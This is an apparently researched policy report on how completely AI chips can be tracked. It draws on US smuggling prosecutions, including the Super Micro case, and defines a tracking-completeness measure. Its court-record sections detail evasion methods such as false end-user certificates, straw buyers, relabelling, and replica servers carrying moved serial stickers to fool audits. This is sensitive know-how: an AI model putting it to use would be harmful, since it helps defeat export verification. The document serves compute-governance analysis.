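# What smuggled AI chips show about how completely AI chips can be tracked

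## What is recorded when an AI chip is sold

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running artificial intelligence models. Most of the chips discussed in this report are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centers, such as the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300. They are rarely used alone. A manufacturer mounts several, commonly eight, in a server, a computer built to sit in a rack with others, and a data center links many servers into a cluster. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that developing a leading AI model in 2023 took thousands or tens of thousands of chips.

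Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the more powerful of these chips to China. Prosecutors, journalists and researchers have since reported that large numbers still reach China through third countries, cloud firms and shell companies (firms with little business of their own, which hide the real buyer). Most of these cases are still allegations. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles them, puts the total at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit of computing power calculated by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of one Nvidia H100.

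The smuggling cases matter beyond export law because several proposals for supervising AI development, some modelled on nuclear treaties, depend on governments knowing where the chips are. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives three reasons why chips look promising to monitor: training needs power-hungry physical infrastructure, governments can deny chips to a buyer, and engineers can count the operations a chip performs. Nobody has yet run such a treaty, but for four years one government has tried to keep one kind of chip out of one country, against people with the money and motive to get around the ban, and some of the failures are now public. How much they reveal about tracking depends on what people recorded about the chips in the first place.

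### From Nvidia to the data center

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes by which an H100 can reach a data center in Southeast Asia. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and others buy from a reseller, which has usually bought from a distributor. There are only a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they rarely sell to the final customer. There are many resellers, most of them small, and they are spread around the world.

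If the H100 takes the longest route, each company that handles it keeps its own records, mainly for billing and warranty, and the exporter also has a legal duty to file. Assuming ordinary commercial practice, the records are roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the company there records | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | The chip's serial number, its direct buyer, the delivery address | Nvidia; BIS if it asks |
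| Server maker | Which chips went into which server, the server's serial number, its buyer | The server maker; BIS if it asks |
| Exporter, for goods leaving the United States | The parties, the quantity and the declared destination, in a filing made before shipment | BIS, the Census Bureau, and Customs and Border Protection |
| Distributor, then reseller | An invoice and a delivery address for the next buyer | Each firm for its own sales; US officials with difficulty, if the firm is abroad |
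| Data center | An intake record and, usually, an inventory of each rack by serial number | The operator; an inspector who visits |

No one in this chain sees all of it. Nvidia's records may stop at the server maker, and the reseller's invoice may be the only document that names the data center. A serial number could link the two if both firms recorded it and someone had the right to compare their records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, has legal authority to review the American part of the paper trail. Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear whether BIS does so systematically. They think following every chip's full trail is not feasible, because there are too many intermediaries in too many jurisdictions. They would have auditors trace a random sample instead.

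The export filing is the closest thing the US government has to a general record. The exporter or its freight forwarder submits it through a government system before the goods leave, and receives a transaction number as proof. The public cannot read the filings, for reasons of commercial confidentiality and national security. BIS can learn mainly quantities and end users from them and from license applications. This information gives a total of past shipments, not the number of chips on site today. For example, a filing that records 800 chips going to a firm in Malaysia in March does not show whether the firm still had them in April. The system is also built around goods that leave the United States, so a server assembled in Taiwan and shipped straight to Malaysia produces no such filing.

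The data center's own inventory is therefore the only record of where the chip is on a given day. The ordinary record-keeping rules for exporters do not cover inventory logs. If the chip were gone, the data center would have to falsify its own inventory to hide that.

Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens to a chip after a distributor or reseller has sold it on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. They cannot deliberately ignore warning signs in a transaction, because these create a duty to inquire. Foreign resellers are liable too, since American export law still applies to the chips abroad, but to enforce it against them officials may need company records, and perhaps inspections, in another country. Each seller therefore has good reason to check the next buyer but little reason to check later ones.

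### Which sales needed a license

Export controls work through licenses. BIS specifies which goods an exporter needs a license to ship, and to which destinations and buyers. When the rules require no license, the exporter ships without applying for one, so BIS has no application to examine.

AI chips came under this system on October 7, 2022, through a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later revised in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original rule dealt mainly with China and Macau, and it identified a controlled chip partly by the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a test and adopted performance density, which is roughly computing speed per unit of chip area. The revision also extended the license requirement to 43 countries, according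 to a lawyers' summary, Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS was already responding to smuggling, or something close to it. It had observed Chinese entities using third countries to divert or gain access to restricted goods, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* recounts, and the countries it added included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

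Nvidia then sold China the H20, a weaker chip designed to fit the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20 too, which the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* describes as a move to prevent the sales. But in December 2025 the administration opened a licensed route to China for the H200, a far more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added the change to the regulations on January 15, 2026. The agency had applied a presumption of denial to applications to send certain chips to China and Macau, refusing them unless it found a strong reason to agree. It now reviews them case by case.

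This last change makes tracking harder. In November 2025, an H200 in a Chinese data center was strong evidence that somebody had broken the export rules. A year later, an H200 there may have come in under license, so the model name alone no longer shows whether it was smuggled. An investigator would need the chip's serial number and a list of the serial numbers that went to China lawfully.

The license requirement based on destination did not cover Singapore or Malaysia until November 2026. Before then, it applied to countries on three BIS lists, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS keeps those lists for long-standing concerns, such as missile technology and arms embargoes, and neither Singapore nor Malaysia is on them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a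 license for these chips worldwide, with compliance due on May 15 of that year. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and left the older country limits in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. On November 19, 2026, a new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), introduced license requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States.

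The older rules also required a license for any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever it took delivery. Whether a shipment to Singapore needed a license therefore depended on who owned the buyer, and the seller learned that largely from the buyer. A shell company with a local owner on paper could order chips without a license.

Diverted goods typically passed through countries that American restrictions did not cover, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. The article also cites Nvidia's sales to Singapore, a city with few users for the chips. Those sales more than doubled after the controls began, to nearly 18 percent of the total. The increase is weaker evidence of diversion than it seems, because a customer can pay from one country and take delivery in another. Revenue by country therefore does not show where the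 hardware went.

### The partial records

No public or international register covers all AI chips. In October 2023, CNAS wrote that a primary problem for enforcement was that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. It proposed a central ownership registry, to which owners would report every resale, loss and destruction. Chip registries were still only proposals when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026. He criticizes the export controls for assuming that officials can check the user and use of a chip after its sale, and can detect diversion through third countries, without providing the means to do either. Avellar and Grunewald identify the same gap in planning data center inspections, because an inspector needs a list of the chips that should be in a building to confirm that the right ones are there.

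The makers' sales records are probably the most complete of the partial records, since a company rarely sells a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars without an invoice. But these records are private, and they become less complete after the first sale. The American export filings cover one further step, with the limits already described.

Data centers usually keep a running inventory, which would show if a chip were missing, but they keep it for their own purposes, and the ordinary export rules do not require one. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a program that did, the Data Center Validated End User program, under which BIS approved certain foreign data centers in advance and the data centers kept inventory logs and reported twice a year. The November 2026 rule abolished that program, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms. The same rule created a monthly report,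 which exporters must file when they use the exclusion for US-owned recipients in the five newly licensed countries. The report must identify the parties, product classifications, quantities and processing performance, along with other required information, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), which does not list serial numbers among the items. On that description, the report is another record of sales and cannot replace a count of the chips in a data center.

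Some transit countries have begun keeping their own records. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reports that since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to move high-performance US chips through its territory, including chips only in transit. The permits record only the shipments that somebody declares. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister also said that data centers in the country would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power figures could at least reveal a data center that claims thousands of chips but draws too little electricity to run them.

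Records can also become inaccurate without any crime, because chips fail and operators replace them. CNAS roughly estimated, from a manufacturer's specification and an assumption about heavy use, that perhaps 5 percent of A100s in busy data centers fail each year. If nobody reports scrapped chips, a register slowly fills with entries for hardware that no longer exists, and someone who sold a chip can claim that it broke.

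### Tracking completeness

The quality of a register can be put as a single number. Let N be all the computing power that exists, in H100e, and let U be the part of it whose whereabouts the register lacks or has wrong, whether as to the place or the holder. Then

tracking completeness = 1 − U/N.

If 2 million H100e exist and the register has wrong or missing entries for 100,000 of them, it is 95 percent complete. Computing power is a better measure of completeness than the number of chips, because 1,000 missing chips, each twice as fast as an H100, matter as much as 2,000 missing H100s.

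A figure for how completely chips are tracked is meaningful only if we know which register it describes and how precisely the register must locate each chip. Nvidia's sales ledger and a government's export filings would give different figures on the same day. An entry that places a chip with a certain company in Malaysia may have the right country but the wrong building, which is accurate enough for an export official but useless to an inspector trying to find the chip.

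U is the awkward term. Nobody observes it directly, since a chip whose true location everyone knew would not be in it for long. What investigators have is D, the diverted computing power they have identified so far. If they find a share r of all diversions (the detection rate), and if diversion is the only source of error, then U = D/r and

completeness = 1 − D/(rN).

If N is still 2 million and the known cases come to 20,000 H100e, completeness is 99 percent if investigators have found everything, 98 percent if they have found half, and 90 percent if they have found a tenth. The same court records are therefore consistent with either an excellent register or a fairly poor one, and it is impossible to tell which without an independent estimate of r.

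Delays in detection make the register less complete even if investigators eventually find every diverted chip. Suppose smugglers divert 3,000 H100e every month and investigators find all of them, but 20 months later on average. At any moment, the register has the wrong location for about 3,000 × 20 = 60,000 H100e, or 3 percent of N in this example. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the register is corrected once a diversion is discovered. An indictment may allege that servers went to China without establishing which building they are in now.

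### How a record fails

A chip may have no entry at all. This is probably rare for Nvidia's products, because the company sells each chip to somebody and bills for it. Chips are more likely to be missing if they were sold before a register opened, as a great many were (CNAS put the stock of exported controlled chips at about 1 million in 2023), or if their makers are outside the system. Huawei's Ascend processors, for instance, do not appear in Nvidia's books or in American export filings. Unrecorded chips could be the largest gap for an international agreement, and cases of smuggled Nvidia hardware offer almost no evidence about the size of that gap.

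The entry may also be correct while someone undeclared uses the chip. For example, the chip may be in the right rack, held by the company on the invoice, and a customer in another country may rent its computing power over a network. A&O Shearman explains that companies headquartered in China have been able to rent restricted chips this way from data centers elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia. This does not lower tracking completeness, because U counts only chips whose recorded place or holder is wrong. A register could therefore score 100 percent without showing who trained what. Largely for this reason, Avellar and Grunewald separate the methods for verifying where a chip is, who acquires or accesses it, and what it is used for.

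Smuggling mostly produces the remaining kind of failure, a stale entry, in which the register lists the chip at a place it has left. Smugglers need genuine Nvidia hardware, and they usually buy it, directly or through a front, from a chain of sellers who keep books, so the first sale is on record. After that, a source familiar with the trade told The Economist, the goods often pass through several jurisdictions and front companies, with doctored export papers and false labels. Sometimes the chip never went to the declared destination at all, which has the same effect on a count. A lawful resale that nobody reports also leaves a stale entry, so a stale entry alone does not prove an offense.

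An out-of-date entry in a sales record looks the same as an accurate one, so someone has to check the equipment in person, and even that may fail. In a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, summarized by Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors describe a scheme that allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. If the allegation is right, an inspector who compared the stickers with a list would have found nothing wrong.

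## Court records: how chips left the declared route

To convict someone of diverting chips, prosecutors have to set out who bought the hardware, what paperwork they used and often how much they paid. Their filings are therefore the most detailed public account of how records of a chip's location end up wrong, though they give only the prosecution's side until a defendant responds.

Most of the quantities below are allegations, because they come from criminal complaints and indictments, which don't prove anything against the defendant. A criminal complaint, with which an American case may begin, is a charge that rests on an investigator's sworn account. In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, for example, Fox (2025), a BIS special agent, swears that his statement is true to the best of his knowledge. An indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's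 evidence and decide whether it justifies a trial. A guilty plea is proof, but only against the person who enters it and only of what that person admits.

### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns servers made by the Californian company Super Micro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) points out that Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke the company's own rules.

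The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm ("Company-1") to order Super Micro servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say that a logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and that they went on to China, though neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a license to send them there.

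The sales depended on the claim that Company-1 was the end user. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the firm is in Thailand, and a sale to a genuine Thai user needed no license at the time. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives supported the claim with false documents, which persuaded Super Micro to allocate servers to the firm. Tom's Hardware also reports that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware.

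According to prosecutors, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The $510 million is the only sum they expressly describe as diverted. However, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes another line of the indictment, according to which Company-1 could not store or use such quantities and "most of the servers" it ordered for the defendants went to China through brokers. Most of $2.5 billion is at least $1.25 billion, and Epoch AI uses a range from that figure to the full $2.5 billion.

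Both sums are in dollars, so the number of chips has to be estimated. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, assuming half were B200s. At eight chips per server, that would be about 10,000 servers. At the same average price, the $510 million would have bought about 16,000 chips in 2,000 servers. The dollar figures are a better guide to the quantity than an FBI official's statement, which differs between two nearly identical press releases. The Justice Department's release quotes the official as mentioning only "hundreds of servers", which would fit $510 million only if each server cost more than half a million dollars. The release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, has "significant quantities" instead.

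The surge in spring 2025 was plausibly a rush to ship chips before new export restrictions took effect in May. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut 2026) quotes text messages from the indictment in which Liaw urged a Company-1 executive to hurry orders through before the restrictions and offered to ship 512 B200s by February. The restrictions were presumably those of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. If so, the rule increased the flow of chips in the weeks before its start date.

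### The faked inspections

Company-1 was a conspicuous customer. By fiscal 2024 it was Super Micro's eleventh-largest worldwide, with $99.7 million in revenue, and its orders were still growing. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, held shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted.

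The first audit began in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor inside Super Micro to do it. He also allegedly helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data center space for the servers it was buying, so an auditor who relied on the leases would have been checking one false document against another.

Super Micro scheduled a stricter audit for August 2025, and this time someone had to see the hardware. Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes, after the real machines had gone to China. According to Gerut, Sun's plan called for about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. Prosecutors say that during the audit Super Micro's compliance worker was elsewhere, at entertainment that Company-1 paid for.

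In Gerut's account of the indictment, Sun texted Liaw that this audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 servers in three warehouses. Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days. The figure of 2,107 is a count of servers the auditors believed they had checked, not of servers smuggled. If Epoch AI's conversion is roughly right, Company-1 had ordered several times as many over the whole period. It is less clear how many of the 2,107 were replicas, since Gerut writes of hundreds and the Department of Justice of thousands.

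In December 2025 BIS sent its own officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared them to be. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attached stickers to the replicas and their boxes, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras recorded this. Sun then allegedly met the officer under the name "Michael", claimed to work for Company-1's law firm and answered questions about the servers.

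Press accounts disagree about where the stickers came from. Tom's Hardware reports that workers took them off the real servers, while The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes a man peeling one from a server box. The Justice Department says only that stickers were removed and attached, on boxes and replicas. The source of the stickers matters for designing a register. If the smugglers kept the original stickers and sent the servers on without them, each serial number would still be visible in only one place. If they printed copies, two machines would carry the same number, and someone who could see both would know that one was false.

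The smugglers' deception evidently worked in the August audit, because sales continued. The December visit is a less clear success. The Justice Department calls it an attempt to pass an inspection and does not claim that the BIS officer was deceived. Prosecutors charged the three men about three months after that visit.

According to the indictment, the compliance staff noticed that something was wrong early enough to stop shipments and order two audits. David Rybicki, a white-collar defense lawyer at K&L Gates, was therefore a little unfair when he told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function apparently had not detected the scheme. The staff did not establish what was wrong, and people senior to them allegedly helped prevent them from doing so. A company's internal record is much less reliable if the people who profit from a sale can also choose the auditor.

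Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The terms of his agreement with prosecutors are not public. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for November 2, 2026. Chang is a fugitive. Sun's plea is very strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China or what Liaw knew.

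Company-1 appears to be a different firm from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has not been charged, so the missing hardware linked to each firm is different. Singapore has its own inquiry into Super Micro. Its Home Affairs Ministry said on November 13, 2026, that the company had cooperated only to a limited extent, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive.

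### Smaller cases in which chips reportedly got through

Some schemes did not need a large foreign customer. In the case US officials named Operation Gatekeeper, at least some of the hardware left directly from the United States. Haochun Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to realamericasvoice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*, which cites the Justice Department's announcement. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

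The $160 million includes attempted exports, so converting all of it into smuggled chips would probably give several times the number that reached China. Epoch AI takes from the plea deal a figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. At $25,000 each, a price implied by Epoch AI's figures for other cases, they would have cost about $44 million, a little over a quarter of the $160 million and fairly close to the sum wired from China. The comparison is rough because H200s cost more and some of the chips went to other places.

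Two other men face charges in the same operation. Prosecutors say that associates of Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, bought Nvidia GPUs through straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else. The buyers claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers at several American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm and agreed that the inspectors would be told not to mention China.

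The Florida case is smaller. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people living in the United States. Prosecutors say two of them, Hon Ning "Mathew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li, used a supposed real estate business in Tampa, Janford Realtor, to buy GPUs and ship them through Thailand and Malaysia. Another defendant, Brian Raymond of Alabama, allegedly supplied the firm and received $2 million from it.

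Prosecutors say 400 A100s reached China this way between October 2024 and January 2025. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, counts the H200s among the successful shipments. Gerut's version is more likely to be right, because the government is asking the court for forfeiture of those 50 chips, which it would struggle to seize if they were in China. The 400 older A100s equal only 126 H100e, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's figure for the Super Micro case.

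In October 2026 prosecutors in California charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, he and others allegedly used false paperwork to send the servers to Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, then on to buyers in China, including the government. If the servers held H100s, $300 million would have bought around 10,000 of them. Epoch AI's careful table of known cases, published in April 2026, has no entry for Earthmade, so the total for 2023 and 2024 may well rise again.

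Epoch AI has the best available counts for two other cases. It lists about 1,600 H100s for ALX Solutions, another company accused of diverting chips. It also lists about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million for a man named Li Ming and about 10,000 worth $250 million for a company named Aperia. These two entries appear to belong to Singapore's fraud case over server purchases. Both work out to exactly $25,000 per chip, which suggests that Epoch AI divided a dollar amount by an assumed price. The counts would be quite different if the servers held other chips. American export rules are not Singapore law, so a prosecutor there has reason to charge someone with lying to a supplier instead of with the export itself. Such a charge can succeed without proof of where the servers went.

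Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan has indicted nine people over exports of B300s to China. The B300 is among Nvidia's newest chips, so the trade has kept up with Nvidia's releases.

### The orders that failed

In one American prosecution, no one has alleged that the chips ever left the country. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta began planning purchases in the name of companies in Thailand in May 2023. In October, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of which held chips that needed a license for export to China. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million in advance.

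English then asked the server maker to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about a compliance review. The server maker replied that Zheng's company was in China, and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai buyer on the thread. In February, the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai end user and could not, and the sale did not go through. In April, English tried again with a second Thai company and an order for 500 servers, and that failed too.

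Some of the quantities are uncertain. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* cites a December 2023 purchase order for 232 servers at $61.8 million, which may be part of the October order or a later version of it. CRN also reports that the April request was for 500 H100 chips, while the Department of Justice says it was for 500 servers. Each server holds eight chips, so the two figures differ by a factor of eight. The documents were criminal complaints, and when Gerut wrote about the case in May 2026, the government still had until June to decide on formal charges.

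Nvidia told CRN that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well", because the would-be smugglers never received GPUs. That seems correct for these two orders. During a review, the buyers could not convincingly say who would really use the chips, and a $170 million deal collapsed. But this check happened before delivery, when refusing the order meant only losing a sale, whereas after delivery somebody has to find the chips.

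The case is much weaker evidence about screening in general. CRN identifies the server maker as probably Super Micro, based on the model number on the purchase order. If that is right, the company that turned away English and his Thai buyers in early 2024 was allegedly beginning, in the same period, to supply Company-1 with servers that would go to China. The obvious difference is that English was an outsider who copied a man with a Chinese company into a compliance discussion, while Company-1 allegedly had a co-founder of the manufacturer pushing its orders through. Company-1 also had leases to show.

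The orders that passed screening were worth far more than those that failed. At the prices in the complaint, the two Thai orders that failed were worth at most about $300 million together, while the alleged diversions to China from Company-1 reached $510 million within a few weeks. Hao Global, Earthmade and Janford Realtor also obtained chips, though probably not directly from Nvidia. It is not publicly known how closely Nvidia itself checked Company-1, so the comparison is a better test of screening along the whole chain of sellers than of screening by Nvidia's own staff.

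The comparison is also biased against Nvidia, because a refused order rarely leads to a prosecution. This one did after someone anonymously emailed BIS screenshots of the correspondence, and border officers later found the group's messages on Kelly's phone. Sellers may have turned away many other suspicious buyers without anyone hearing of it. Court records therefore can't be used to estimate the share of bad orders that screening stops, although they do show that very large ones got through.

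After the Florida charges, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said, in Maruccia's paraphrase, that the company's export control system follows all GPU transactions, including sales of older models on secondary markets. The 400 A100s in that case were older models, and the alleged buyer was a real estate firm. Nvidia's system may have registered the sale, but if so, that was not enough to prevent the export.

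The table sets the completed shipments beside the failed ones.

| Case | Alleged route | Chips or dollars | Allegedly reached China | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | United States and Taiwan to a Southeast Asian company, then China | About $2.5 billion of servers | At least $510 million, and "most" of the total | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is a fugitive |
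| Gatekeeper: Hao Global | United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | At least $160 million, including attempts | 1,776 H100s | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| Gatekeeper: Gong and Yuan | American warehouses to China and Hong Kong | No separate figure | No separate figure | Charged in late 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | Florida through Thailand and Malaysia | 400 A100s, 50 H200s and 10 supercomputers | The 400 A100s; officials stopped the rest | Charged in November 2025 |
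| Earthmade | California through Malaysia and Singapore | Over $300 million of servers | Over $300 million | Charged in October 2026 |
| ALX Solutions | To China | About 1,600 H100s | Unclear | Alleged |
| Singapore fraud case | Through Singapore | About $390 million | Unclear | Charged with fraud |
| Taiwan case | Taiwan to China | B300s | No figure | Nine people indicted in 2026 |
| Thailand orders | United States through Thailand | 750 servers for about $170 million, then 500 more | None | Criminal complaints in March 2026 |

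### Where each record became false

In most of these cases, the first false entry was the end user's name, which the buyer supplied before anything shipped. English signed a certificate naming a false end user for each of his Thai companies. Company-1's executives allegedly did much the same with letters and records, and Lui is accused of misstating both the end user and the destination. The seller's records could still be accurate in every other respect. For example, Company-1 did order, pay for and receive the servers.

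The method is older than AI chips. In 2006 Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. BIS had found six shipments between 2001 and 2003 that went through a distributor in Dubai, and charged the company with falsely stating in export declarations that it needed no license. The declarations listed a real product and a real first buyer. None of the three men charged in 2026 was a defendant in the earlier case.

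In the Super Micro case of 2026, the recorded user was wrong before the recorded location was. An entry placing a server at Company-1's warehouse was true when the server arrived, and became out of date when the logistics company repacked the server and sent it on, perhaps only days later. The replicas came later, when Super Micro and BIS wanted to check the entry. If a register had required each buyer to confirm delivery, Company-1's confirmation would have been true.

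Gatekeeper differs because a search of export filings for GPUs would not have found the chips. The alleged straw purchasers presented some of the GPUs as bound for American customers, so the sellers' books would have placed those chips in the United States. At the warehouses, the name was removed from the chips, and the shipping papers described them as generic computer parts. An analyst who subtracted recorded exports from total sales would therefore have counted them as still in the country. The Florida shipments also began with a domestic sale, to a company in Tampa. A register that covered only foreign data centers would have no entry for such chips.

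### From a charge to a number of chips

The most useful part of a court record for a register is its detail about people and documents. Prosecutors can obtain private messages, bank transfers and a seller's internal files, which journalists and statisticians cannot demand. Because prosecutors have these powers, the public knows that a compliance hold existed and that somebody lifted it, which would be very difficult to learn from shipping data.

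The quantities in court records are less certain. Prosecutors can prove an offense with a sum of money as well as with a chip count. To convert that sum into a number of chips, a reader has to assume a chip model and a price, as Epoch AI evidently did for Singapore. A total may also combine attempted and completed exports, as it does for Hao Global. Such figures can be good enough for sentencing and forfeiture, but an error of a factor of two or three in a single large case would change the estimate of how much computing power is missing. The Super Micro case alone accounts for about half of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known cases.

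Court records also cover only schemes that somebody discovered and a prosecutor could bring to court. American cases depend on a witness, a tip or a seized phone, and usually on a defendant within reach of American police. A Chinese buyer who worked through a foreign reseller, had no partner in the United States and sent no careless messages would be much less likely to appear in them. The known cases may therefore include too many clumsy smugglers, like the group that put its plans in a chat named "GPU Partnership", and too few competent ones.

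Even after a successful prosecution, the location of the chips may remain unknown. In the Super Micro case, investigators have messages that discuss where in China the servers were to go, so the government probably has some addresses, but it has not published them. An address from 2025 would also show only where a server first went, since a buyer in China can resell it. The forfeiture claim in Florida is for 50 H200s that never left American control, and the 400 A100s are presumably still in use somewhere.

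## Cloud companies: missing inventory and rented computing power

Outsiders often learn how many chips a suspected smuggler bought, but almost never how many it still has. Singapore prosecutors, for example, say two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, that is about 7,300 chips, and no public list shows where they are now. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is the one large case with figures for both chips bought and chips still held.

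Megaspeed is a neocloud, a firm that buys AI chips and rents out their computing power. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese games company, and soon became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. Its imports began in June 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*, which carries a Bloomberg report. Indonesian customs recorded 60 servers with H200s that month, and another 30 with H800s entered Malaysia. Megaspeed went on to buy about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other company in Southeast Asia.

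### The 50,000 missing chips

Bloomberg published two counts of Megaspeed's hardware, both of which Epoch AI quotes. Trade records show that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding and November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips, the series that includes the B200 and B300, according to Thairath, a Thai newspaper. Nvidia, however, cataloged Megaspeed-owned servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs across the company's sites. The difference is

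136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs,

or 37 percent of the imports. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the missing chips were B200s and converts them into about 111,000 H100e.

Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The US Justice Department is running a criminal investigation, but prosecutors have not charged the company, which denies wrongdoing. A gap of this size could have several causes, some of them ordinary.

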